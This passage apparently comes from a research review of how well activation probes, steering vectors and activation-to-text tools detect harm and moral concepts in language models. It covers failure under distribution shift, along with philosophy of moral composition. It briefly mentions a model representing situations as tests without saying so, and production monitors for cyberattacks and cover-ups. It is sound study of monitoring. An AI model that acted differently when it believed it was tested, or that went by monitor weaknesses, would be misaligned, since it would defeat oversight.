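Since HarmBench and AdvBench contain no harmless prompts, a probe's accuracy on them is the share of prompts that score above its threshold. Suppose harmful prompts score about 4 on familiar data and harmless ones about −4, with the threshold at 0. If something about the format of a new dataset lowers every score by 5, its harmful prompts will score about −1 and comparable harmless ones about −9. The probe now misses every harmful prompt, but moving the threshold to −5 would restore its accuracy. Its AUC would still be perfect, because AUC depends only on ranking and the probe still ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

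The results for Dolly give a rough check on whether the probes ranked prompts poorly or only had a displaced threshold. In 14 of the 28 comparisons, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. For example, one Gemma probe flagged 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. The probes seem to have ranked prompts poorly in these cases, because a lower threshold would catch more harmful prompts but also flag more of Dolly. In the other 14, a displaced threshold may explain much of the error.

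In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts are meant to sound harmful. The probes ranked prompts less accurately on OR-Bench, with an AUC of 0.67–0.84, compared with 0.88–0.93 on unseen types of XSTest prompt. The threshold also transferred poorly. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. The probes kept a mediocre ability to rank prompts, although the threshold result alone would suggest they had almost stopped working.

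David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, also tested probes on HarmBench and AdvBench, using AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They used 13 datasets, nine of them with harmful prompts, and tested probes on each dataset after training them on the others. Across three models, the AUC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones was 0.98 to 0.99 on AdvBench and 0.81 to 0.89 on HarmBench. These results are far better than the earlier figures suggest, but the training data, models and layers also differed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the change of measure. A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful monitor. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the same probes caught 17 to 31% of HarmBench prompts.

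### Uncertainty probes and information that survives

Another way to rule out a displaced threshold is to score only the ranking from the start. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) does this for more than 2,000 probes that predict whether a model's answer is reliable. Its measure is 1 if a probe ranks answers perfectly by quality and 0 if it does no better than chance.

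For short answers from a Llama model, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data. It scored 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets, and 0.32 after training on a single dataset from another task. For long answers, the score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, though it fell somewhat less when a language model judged the answers' quality. A method with no training, which uses the probability the model gave to its own answer, scored 0.57 on the short answers. As with harmful requests, the model's own output was a better guide than a probe trained on other data. Only one of the trained methods ever beat the untrained method on unfamiliar data, and only narrowly.

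Stacey and colleagues then trained separate probes on each dataset, and linear probes could still do well. The activations still contained information about reliability, but how they encoded it seemed to differ between datasets.

A small example shows how this could happen to a concept of harm. Suppose harmless stories sit at (0, 0, 0), harmful stories about crime at (4, 0, 0), and harmful stories about medicine at (0, 4, 0). The difference of means for crime is (4, 0, 0), which gives every medical story a score of 0, whether or not it is harmful. A new probe trained on medicine classifies them all correctly. Training on equal numbers from both domains gives the direction (2, 2, 0) with a threshold of 4, and harmful stories from either domain then score 8. But if harm to simulated minds showed up in the third coordinate, this probe would still give those stories a score of 0.

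### What a failed or successful probe says about the concept

A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. The same failure could mean any of the following:

- The model has one general representation of harm, and the probe learned something else.
- The model represents harm separately in each domain, and the probe learned only one of these representations.
- The model represents nothing that distinguishes the new cases.

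If a fresh probe trained on the new cases succeeds, that counts against the last possibility but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Training the probe also requires labels for those cases. People can supply them for medicine, but they may disagree about the right label for an unprecedented case.

Testing one direction across many domains, including some not used to find it, is more informative. David and Fomin computed a direction as the difference between mean activations on malicious and harmless prompts, using all but one source of attacks, and tested it on the remaining source. The AUC was 0.93 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen, so these models seem to have something like a general direction for malicious requests. Gemma's AUC was 0.74, and its directions from different sources were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. But when the researchers added a short instruction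 after the prompt and took the activations at the end of the instruction, Gemma's AUC rose to about 0.93. When the instruction asked the model to classify the prompt, the similarity between directions rose to 0.90. Gemma's directions therefore differed partly because of where in the text the researchers had measured activations.

Activations can also change considerably without harming a probe's performance. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions of those models that were trained further, either as chat assistants or on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, and some of the rotation was probably in directions that the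 probe ignores. Directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts. Measuring how far a direction has rotated is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

Similarly, success on new data doesn't prove that a probe measures the intended concept. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, Tsatsos's probes easily beat a classifier that used only the text. But on OR-Bench, the weakest of the four probes had an AUC of only 0.67, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 0 to 3% of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were responding partly to the appearance of harm.

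A probe could score perfectly on both benchmarks without measuring harm. XSTest labels requests by whether a well-behaved assistant should refuse them, and OR-Bench's labels come from its moderation process. An operator's instruction to delete a simulated mind contains no slur and mentions no weapon or crime, so a probe for refusable requests could correctly score it as routine even if the deletion is a grave harm. Probes and directions for moral foundations, such as those of Yu and colleagues, are closer to the intended concept.

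### Where to read and what to train on

The layer a probe is trained on hardly matters on familiar data but can matter a lot on unfamiliar data. In the tests of Stacey and colleagues, averaged over two models, probes on the middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 on unfamiliar data, while probes on the last layer scored 0.52 and 0.06. But a better layer can't make up for training data that never separate harm from phrasing. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, probes detected 32 to 46% of AdvBench from the middle layer, 34 to 43% from the last, and somewhat less from the first.

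The choice of tokens also affects how well probes work on unfamiliar data. For uncertainty, averaging the activations over the answer's tokens scored 0.27, compared with 0.20 for using only the answer's last token and 0.07 for averaging over both the prompt and the answer. This may not carry over to harmful requests, since a monitor usually has to classify those before the model answers.

Variety in the training data helps more consistently. Stacey and colleagues measured its effect while keeping the amount of data constant. Training on one other dataset from the same task gave 0.26 for Llama and 0.11 for Gemma on short answers, while training on a range of datasets gave 0.46 and 0.35. However, variety doesn't close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. In an earlier study, *Latent Undertow* (2026), David, Fomin and a colleague trained probes for malicious prompts on 28 datasets and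 tested them on a 29th. The best type of probe had an average AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. They conclude that the probes learn a mixture of intent and surface features of the datasets. When every harmful dataset has its own style, adding datasets gives a probe more styles to learn as well as more examples of harm.

Matched pairs address this problem by putting the same words and phrasing on both sides. The probe's clear lead over the text classifier on XSTest suggests that they work, at least for new prompts with the same design. It is less clear how much they help elsewhere. The false alarms on OR-Bench show that the probe was still quite sensitive to alarming language, and Tsatsos didn't train a comparison probe on unmatched prompts. Matched pairs also remove only the confusions their writers had in mind, like the added animals and dolls in the two-feature example.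 A probe trained on pairs about people could learn to separate killing from "killing" a computer process and still tie harm to the human body.

### Different probes and features

A nonlinear probe might better capture a complicated relation between a concept and the activations, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues tried a small neural network as a probe on one model. The network classified 90% of the reworded harmless requests correctly, compared with 83% for their usual probe, but did just as badly on the requests about things like bread. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes can be much less robust than other probes, depending on the training method, but that more elaborate designs brought little further benefit.

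Google's researchers had more success in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Newer probe designs that combine information from many tokens clearly outperformed the usual linear probes, and matched classifiers built on whole language models while using a fraction of the compute. But no design was best for every distribution shift. Engineers can handle this by testing several designs on data similar to what the monitor will process. For an unprecedented moral case, such data may not exist, and the available test sets can't show which design to trust.

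Probes on sparse autoencoder features have done worse in practice than probes on raw activations, even though a feature for harm itself, if the model has one, might help a probe ignore irrelevant information. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on held-out datasets and reports an AUC of 0.838 with autoencoder features and 0.912 with raw activations. It cites an earlier comparison in which probes on such features did worse than ordinary probes in 98% of settings.

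Single neurons can be used as detectors without any labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by looking at the passages that activate them and at what they contribute to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. A detector chosen this way can't pick up an accidental correlation in a labeled training set. But someone still has to decide what a neuron means from passages of existing text, and those passages may fit several ways of extending a concept to new cases, just as labels do.

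### Asking the model, and knowing when to defer

The models in *False Sense of Security* did well when asked for a verdict, and David and Fomin make use of this. After the user's prompt, they add an instruction to classify the prompt as malicious or benign, run the probe at the end of the instruction, and discard the instruction before the model replies. This raised AUC by an average of 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. On HarmBench, Llama's AUC rose from 81 to 91.

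Surprisingly, asking the model to classify the prompt as "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, raised AUC about as much as using the real labels. The real labels worked better only when false alarms had to be rare. With false alarms limited to 1%, they raised the share of attacks caught on Llama by 20 points, while the meaningless letters lowered it by 8. It is still unclear why asking the model to classify makes the activations easier to separate. The probe may also be reading something close to the answer the model is about to give. If so, it could detect malicious prompts well and still repeat the model's mistake about a simulated mind.

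A more modest remedy is to detect when a case is too unfamiliar for the probe. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each case lay from the training data, allowing for how widely those data were spread. As the distance grew, they relied less on the probe and more on the probability the model assigned to its own answer. On unfamiliar short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.26 to 0.46 for the probe alone. The gain came almost entirely from the fallback, and the method didn't work for long answers, where the fallback was no better than chance. A harm probe could similarly pass unfamiliar cases to a person, but only if their activations differed from those of the training data. It would miss a case about a simulated mind if the model represented it much like an ordinary file deletion.

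### Tools that translate activations into text

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need no list of concepts or labeled cases, so they might reveal a distinction that nobody thought to probe for. Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. But training rewards the autoencoders' descriptions only for how well the original activations can be rebuilt from them, not explicitly for being faithful or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

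Value concepts pose a further difficulty because the part that writes the descriptions, which starts as a copy of the model under study, may itself extend a concept to a new case. If it describes the deletion of a simulated mind as "killing someone", the model under study may treat the two as alike, or the describing part may have introduced the similarity while writing the description.

In a December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which proved difficult, toward work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier, and tools that do this now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The need for them is growing, since OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.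 But the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This assessment concerns unwanted behavior such as cyberattacks and cover-ups, where investigators can compare a tool's reading with what the model did. It is harder to check whether a model has extended "harm" correctly to a simulated mind, because the model's actions don't reveal the right answer.

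## Steering vectors in situations unlike those they were made from

A probe can show that a model's activations separate harmful acts from harmless ones, but not that the model uses the difference. Adding a steering vector tests this directly. If adding a harm vector makes a model more likely to object to a theft, the vector influences its behavior, at least for thefts. Researchers could then add the same vector when the model is asked to delete a simulated mind. If the model starts to refuse, they still need to find out why, because the vector might make it refuse everything.

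The effect of steering also depends on its strength, so a test at a single strength could miss an effect or mistake damaged text for one. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) gives an example from early work on sentiment. Steering toward positive sentiment left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but changed "bland" to "tasty" at 1.5. Steering a positive sentence toward negative sentiment at 1.5 produced "the taste is bitter and bitter".

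### Steerability

Most measurements use questions with two possible answers. Before a model chooses its next token, it computes a raw score for each candidate, called a logit. For a question *x* and a steering strength α, let

*m*(*x*, α) = logit of the desired answer − logit of the other answer

Researchers compute *m* at several steering strengths and fit a straight line to the results. Its slope is the vector's steerability, or how much each added unit of steering shifts *m* toward the desired answer.

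Suppose a question asks whether to keep or delete a file, and the desired answer is to keep it. If *m* is −1, 1 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 2. On another question, *m* might be 1.5, 1 and 0.5 at the same strengths, giving a slope of −0.5. This second question is anti-steerable, meaning that the vector makes the desired answer less likely. Someone who saw only the average slope, 0.75, would think the vector worked modestly well.

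Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual questions in this way. They tested two older chat models on 40 datasets, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked much better when the desired answer was "A", and others when it was "B", even though the training data balanced the two letters.

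Tan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing a vector's steerability in a new setting by that of a vector made in that setting. The new settings added an instruction to show more or less of the behavior. Transfer was better than the variation between questions might suggest. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the Llama model and 0.69 for the Qwen model. But steerability fell on average, and vectors for several concepts transferred badly. Transfer also tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behavior that it doesn't already show. The study changed only the instructions around the questions, so it provides little evidence about transfer to new subject matter.

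### Why a single direction can be a poor approximation

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted publicly in February 2026, looked for the cause in the geometry of the activations. A steering vector of the usual kind is an average over pairs of examples:

Δᵢ = *h*(example *i* with the desired answer) − *h*(the same example with the other answer)

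*v* = the mean of all the Δᵢ

If the differences Δᵢ point in different directions, they partly cancel when averaged. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5, but their average is (3, 0), the component they share. It has length 3, and its cosine similarity with each difference is only 0.6.

Braun tested 36 of the same kind of datasets on one model, Llama 2 7B. Two properties of the training activations predicted how well a vector would work:

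- Directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the vector.
- Separability along the vector, which is the distance between the average projections of the two groups, divided by their typical spread.

A typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, because more of the differences canceled out. The relative variation in their lengths was similar across all the datasets, so the greater cancellation came from their directions.

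Better training prompts didn't solve this. Braun wrote the prompts in seven ways, with and without instructions and worked examples. Some of the resulting vectors for the same behavior pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and on 3 to 50% of the questions in individual datasets. Braun concludes that some behaviors have no single direction that represents them well, so adding a constant vector is too simple to control them.

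The evidence is correlational, as Braun acknowledges, and comes from multiple-choice questions. But *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also found the link between separability and steerability across several model families, after controlling for major confounders.

Tan and colleagues point out that a steering vector that works on familiar examples shows only that the concept is roughly linear near those examples, which is local rather than global linearity. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. For the vector to work in an unprecedented case, such as one involving a simulated mind, the same direction would have to represent the same concept in a part of activation space where nobody has tested it.

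### Success on average and failure in rare cases

The effect of a small amount of steering on a single case is approximately

*m*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *m*(*h*) + α *v* · ∇*m*(*h*)

Here ∇*m*(*h*) lists how much the answer would change if each activation increased slightly. The case's steerability is therefore *v* · ∇*m*(*h*). If the rest of the network were linear, steerability would be the same for every case. In a real network it depends on *h*, so it can be positive for nearly every case in a test set and negative for an unusual one.

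Suppose that 99 cases in 100 have a steerability of 2 and the other has −3. The average is 1.95, which is hard to distinguish from the 2 it would be if the vector worked equally well in every case. A random test of 100 cases has a 37% chance of including none of the bad ones. If the bad cases all involve a subject that nobody thought to include, a larger test of the same sort won't find them either.

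### Moral steering on questionnaires

The most favorable evidence on moral directions comes from questionnaires. Yu and colleagues made vectors from short scenarios, and these also shifted models' answers to quite different questions, both on a separate questionnaire about personal values and on a question about political ideology. The shifts fit a known pattern in people: those who value loyalty, authority and sanctity more tend to be more conservative. However, later training as an assistant changed the strength of the effect, more than tripling it in one Llama model and cutting it by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models.

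A smaller study had much worse results. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, made a vector from one sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal. On a scale from 6 to 36, it raised the loyalty score of Google's Gemma 4 by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Subtracting the vector should have lowered loyalty but raised it by 1 point. In two Qwen models, the vector almost erased the differences between the five foundations. A vector from a single pair is crude, and Andersen and Dichas chose its strength on a different model, so these failures are only weak evidence against vectors built from hundreds of scenarios. They do show that a rise in the target score isn't enough to establish that a vector works as intended, because other scores can rise just as much.

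Liga and colleagues found a similar lack of specificity with far better controls. In each of their 14 models, a single direction shifted judgments about morality, manners and prudence, as well as descriptions of good and bad things. A researcher who had tested it only on moral questions could easily have called it a moral direction.

### Held-out dilemmas

Few experiments have tested steering vectors for moral reasoning on dilemmas that weren't used to make the vectors. The most careful is in Xu and Sun (2026), *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They made vectors for utilitarianism and for Kantian ethics, a form of deontology. They used part of a set of 64 dilemmas from two collections, and made each vector from the difference between a model's activations when instructed to apply the framework and when given a neutral instruction. They then steered three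 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on other dilemmas from the same collections, eight at first and 24 more for the main configuration. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework.

Their main measure was selectivity:

selectivity = change in the target framework's score − change in the rival's score

Telling a model which framework to use gave a selectivity of 0.75 to 1, while the vectors averaged close to zero. No configuration in the main experiment reached 1/12, the threshold Xu and Sun had set for a useful effect. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors changed both scores in nearly the same way and sometimes produced identical responses.

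One can write the two vectors as *s* + *d* and *s* − *d*, where *s* is what they share and *d* is what distinguishes them. The distinguishing part made up only 5 to 8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part closely resembled the effect of asking the model to apply some unnamed ethical framework. Steering with *d* alone worked somewhat better at high strengths, and recovered a quarter to two fifths of an instruction's selectivity before the responses deteriorated. The method can succeed when two targets share less, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone moved responses in opposite directions.

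A vector made by comparing "consider who is harmed" with a neutral instruction could have the same defect and mostly steer a model toward ethics in general. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by contrasting each foundation with the others.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to steer how much a model responds to context. They rewrote dilemmas to stress the good consequences of breaking a rule, describe suffering vividly, or replace a stranger with a family member. They used the average change this caused in the model's activations as the steering vector. On 32 held-out dilemmas, adding the vector to a small Llama model increased the effect of the rewriting, and subtracting it reduced the effect. Steering lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 percentage points.

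It isn't clear that this is sensitivity to context. The average gave more weight to dilemmas where the rewriting had made the model more likely to break the rule, and no weight to those where it had made the model less likely to. The outcome measure was also the probability of breaking the rule, so a vector that made rule-breaking more or less likely in every situation would give much the same results. Strong negative steering even reversed the effect, making the model less willing to break a rule for a family member than for a stranger. Sauter and Schirmer note that they had no control with morally irrelevant changes, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

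All these held-out dilemmas resemble the ones used to make the vectors. They involve people in recognizable trouble, so they test whether the vectors work on new examples of a familiar kind, not whether they work in unprecedented situations.

### Raising a concept's level and improving its application

Even a vector that reliably strengthened a model's concern about harm might not help it recognize harm in a new place. Suppose the model's harm score is a dot product *w* · *h*. Steering changes the score to

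*w* · (*h* + α*v*) = *w* · *h* + α(*w* · *v*)

Steering adds the same amount to every case's score. If a burglary scores 8 for harm, pruning a hedge 3 and deleting a simulated mind 2, steering that adds 4 gives 12, 7 and 6. With a threshold of 5, the model now treats both the deletion and the pruning as harmful. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have had the same effect. A better judgment would score the deletion above the pruning, but no amount of steering changes their order.

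Real networks aren't linear, so steering can change the order of cases. But the vector is only an average difference between familiar examples, and nothing about how it is made makes the new order likely to be better.

Strengthening a concept that a model misapplies can also do more damage. In the earlier example of an invented species that finds touch agonizing, a model that associates hugs with kindness will recommend hugging a lonely member of the species, and steering the model toward "care" may make it recommend the hug more warmly.

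### An experiment to tell them apart

The test cases should come in pairs that differ in only one stated fact, as in the design of Liga and colleagues. The species finds touch agonizing in one version and pleasant in the other. Researchers make a harm vector from ordinary human stories, choose its strength using other human stories, and apply it unchanged to the pairs. For each version they record the log-odds that the model calls the hug harmful, which are positive when "harmful" is the more likely answer. Log-odds are better than percentages because percentages get squeezed together near 0 and 100.

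| Condition | Touch is agonizing | Touch is pleasant | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Higher level only | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Better application only | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

A change in the average measures the concept's level, and a change in the gap measures its application. In the second row, the level of the harm concept has risen, and the model now gets the harmless version wrong. A wider gap could still come from greater confidence in judgments that were already correct, so the most informative pairs are those the unsteered model ranks in the wrong order. If steering corrects many of these and reverses few of the pairs that were ranked correctly, application has improved.

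The experiment needs two vectors as controls: a random vector of the same length, and a vector for a rival concept, such as authority, made in the same way. A new vector made from other pairs about invented species would show how much any fixed vector could achieve. The same design would also work for directions for pain or consciousness.

It should also include a plain instruction to check what the subject finds painful. An instruction may help the model apply a concept where a vector can't, because the model can refer back to the instruction while working through the details of a case. Xu and Sun found some support for this. They copied the activations an instruction produced at every layer for the prompt's last token into a model that hadn't received the instruction. This recovered at most a tenth of the instruction's selectivity.

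The experiment can only cover cases where invented facts make the right answer clear. If people who know all the facts still disagree about whether deleting a backed-up mind is a harm, researchers can measure how far steering moves the model's verdict, but they can't say whether the new verdict is better.

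## How models combine moral considerations

Many new moral dilemmas combine familiar considerations in new ways. Suppose a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. The familiar considerations here are relieving pain and respecting rules. A model that represented both, and how they interact, could judge the case without having seen one like it. A model can't realistically memorize every combination, since even 30 moral factors make 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

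A representation or verdict is compositional if one can predict it from those of its parts. The simplest rule for combining factors is addition:

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x* is how strongly a factor is present and *w* is its weight, which stays the same in every case. A model that followed this rule could learn 30 weights from ordinary cases and apply them to any combination of factors. Whether it should follow the rule depends on whether moral factors combine by addition, which philosophers dispute.

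### Kagan and the additive fallacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* retells two cases by the philosopher James Rachels about a boy in a bathtub and a greedy cousin who will inherit the family house if the boy dies first. In one case, the cousin finds the boy unconscious and turns on the tap to drown him. In the other, the water is already running, and the cousin lets him drown. Rachels saw no moral difference between the two cases and inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

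Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, named the mistake in this kind of argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This would follow if each factor made its own separate contribution to a total, but factors may interact. Suppose *k* is 1 for killing and 0 for letting die, *m* is 1 if the agent wants the death and 0 otherwise, and

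badness = 5*k* + 10*m* − 5*km*

Without malice, killing is 5 points worse than letting die. With malice, both score 10, so someone who looked only at the two greedy cousins would wrongly conclude that killing has no weight of its own. The last term is an interaction, which makes the effect of one factor depend on another. Kagan concluded that anyone who argues from cases needs a theory of how factors interact.

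If changing one fact in a vignette leaves a language model's verdict unchanged, the model may still give that fact a lot of weight in other cases.

In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) replies that additivity is a significant claim only when the parts can exist independently, as a knife and fork can. A red thing must be some particular shade of red, and presumably a killing must have a motive and a victim. Additivity may also just reflect how we divide things up, since dividing them differently can often restore it. In the bathtub example, counting "malicious killing" as a third factor with a weight of −5 makes the formula additive again.

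Researchers who describe a model's moral verdicts as a sum of factors have to fix the list of factors in advance. If they can add a new factor for every combination, they can describe any set of verdicts this way, but the description predicts nothing about combinations they haven't seen.

### Dancy's holism and the replies

Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature that counts in favor of one act may count against another or not count at all, a view called holism about reasons and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. For example, wiping a sweating man's brow is considerate, which is normally a reason to do it. But if the man is sweating from the effort of torturing someone, Dancy thinks this reason disappears rather than being outweighed by the torture.

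The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes several roles that context can play. One can think of each as changing a factor's weight:

| Role of the context | Example | Change in weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enabler | A promise gives a reason to act only if nobody extracted it under duress | Zero if the enabler is missing |
| Defeater | A funny remark would also be offensive | Falls to zero |
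| Intensifier | The same remark would break an unduly somber mood | Rises |
| Reversal | Breaking a law can be a protest against that law | Changes sign |

Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, can reply by building the exceptions into the reason, so that the reason becomes having freely promised to do something that isn't immoral. Dancy answers that the lack of duress isn't a reason to keep the promise, only a condition for the promise to be one. Generalists can also say that derived reasons vary while a core of basic ones, such as justice or honesty, always counts the same way. The example of the torturer's brow is meant to cast doubt on this too, since being considerate looks like a basic virtue. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002) includes a middle position by Garrett Cullity, on which some considerations can count for an action in one case and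 against it in another, while others always count the same way.

Another reply accepts holism but denies that it rules out principles, because the changes in weight may follow rules. For example, Kant arguably thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in favor of an act when it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that reliable judgment in a full range of new situations requires a finite number of considerations, enablers and defeaters that work in regular ways. Their critics answer that moral skill may fail in utterly novel circumstances.

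The important question is whether a model's rule for combining moral considerations is regular enough to work for combinations it wasn't fitted to. Every trained network has a rule in the trivial sense that its verdict is a fixed function of its input, but that function could amount to a huge list of special cases, which even generalists don't count as a moral principle.

A good model would let moral factors interact where informed people think they interact, and apply the same interactions in new cases. Strict additivity would be a poor ideal because a strictly additive model would always count the considerateness of wiping a torturer's brow in favor of doing it, and would give a coerced promise the same weight as a free one. A model that treated every combination of factors as unique couldn't use what it learned about one combination to judge another.

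### Six foundations and 15 kinds of dilemma

Reblitz-Richardson's probes for the six moral foundations can be used to look for composition inside a model. For each of the 15 pairs of foundations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 short dilemmas, such as the one about the nurse, which sets care against authority. Each dilemma had a matched neutral sentence. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a new probe for each pair to tell its dilemmas from the neutral sentences, and used the probe's weights as the direction for that kind of dilemma.

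If a model built its representation of the nurse's dilemma only from care and authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane that contains the directions for care and authority. The membership score measures how close it comes. It is the squared length of the dilemma direction's projection onto that plane:

*S* = (*d* · *a*)² + (*d* · *b*′)²

Here *d* is the dilemma's direction, *a* is the direction for care, and *b*′ is what remains of the direction for authority after removing its overlap with care. All three have length 1. A score of 1 means *d* lies entirely in the plane containing *a* and *b*′, and a score of 0 means *d* is perpendicular to that plane. With care at (1, 0, 0) and authority at (0, 1, 0), an equal mixture of the two scores 1, while a dilemma at (0.25, 0.25, 0.935) scores 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

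The real scores were close to that last example. The table gives the average over the 15 kinds of dilemma, using each kind's best layer:

| Model | Plane of the dilemma's own two foundations | Planes of foundations not in the dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.118 | 0.044 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.118 | 0.045 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.090 | 0.032 |

The mismatched planes are the right baseline because directions for moral content all partly point the same way, so even planes for the wrong foundations score higher than a random direction, which would score about 0.001. Choosing the best layer inflates the scores. Averaged over all layers of the smallest model, the matching plane scored 0.091 and the mismatched planes 0.039, and the matching plane scored higher at every layer.

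The dilemma directions are related to their components, but in the smallest model about 88% of their squared length lies outside the plane. Adding the other four foundations raised the average score only from 0.091 to 0.109. The two components usually contributed about equally. Dilemmas that shared a foundation had more similar directions than those that didn't. At the layer where the difference was largest, their average cosine similarity was 0.273, compared with 0.196 for dilemmas that didn't share one.

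### What the membership scores show

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the moral conflict itself, with both claims in tension, rather than a judgment about who is right. The probes can't support this conclusion, because they were trained to distinguish moral stories from neutral sentences, and a story about the nurse is moral content whether or not the nurse acted rightly. Equal contributions from care and authority suggest only that the text is about as similar to texts about care as to texts about authority. The model could have reached a verdict and represented it in a direction that these probes don't measure.

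The large remainder might have to do with conflict, but it might also come from a difference in style, since the single-foundation sentences were plain statements and the dilemmas were short narratives. The six foundation directions formed a cluster apart from the dilemma directions, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes mostly to this difference in style.

Noise is another likely cause. Each dilemma probe had more than 2,000 adjustable numbers and only 32 training texts, so its direction depends a lot on which texts it saw. Reblitz-Richardson also computed foundation directions for the 7B model from an independent set of vignettes, and the two versions of each foundation's direction had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21. Squaring these shows that one version explains only about 0.5% to 4.4% of the other. The comparison is rough, because it used only five vignettes per foundation and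 a different method of finding directions. Still, if two directions for the same foundation can differ this much, an 88% remainder isn't good evidence of something special about dilemmas.

The advantage of the matching planes, too, could simply reflect vocabulary. A story about the nurse contains words about both pain and protocols, and the probes used activations averaged over the whole text. Averaging would make the story resemble both kinds of text even if the model never related pain to protocol. The gap between matching and mismatched planes was already 0.035 in the first layer, where the model has done little processing, compared with 0.066 in the last. Roughly half of the effect may therefore come from vocabulary, although the directions in early layers are the least stable.

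Emotional tone is another possible explanation, because Reblitz-Richardson didn't compare the moral texts with equally emotional texts that had no moral content. The mismatched baseline would remove emotion common to all the moral texts, but not feelings tied to one foundation, such as pity in texts about care or disgust in texts about sanctity.

The probes averaged 94% accuracy at their best layers, but this adds little evidence because each test set had only about four examples. The study also trained a separate probe on each kind of dilemma and held out no combinations. It therefore describes how known combinations relate to their parts but does not predict unseen ones.

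### Foundations studied one at a time

*Tracing Moral Foundations* covers more models and has better evidence that the directions affect behavior, but it has little on how models combine moral considerations. Yu and colleagues tested their directions on Reddit posts from a collection of 61,200, keeping only those with a single foundation label and high-confidence annotations. This filter makes sense for checking whether a direction tracks care, but it removes posts that involve both care and authority, which could have shown how models combine the two.

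The study gives reasons to doubt that the foundations are separate components in a model. For each pair of foundations, Yu and colleagues measured the distance between posts about one and posts about the other along the direction meant to separate them, in units of the typical spread within each group. Loyalty and authority were at most 0.27 apart in all 14 models. In one Llama model, they were 0.07 apart, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. They attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance.

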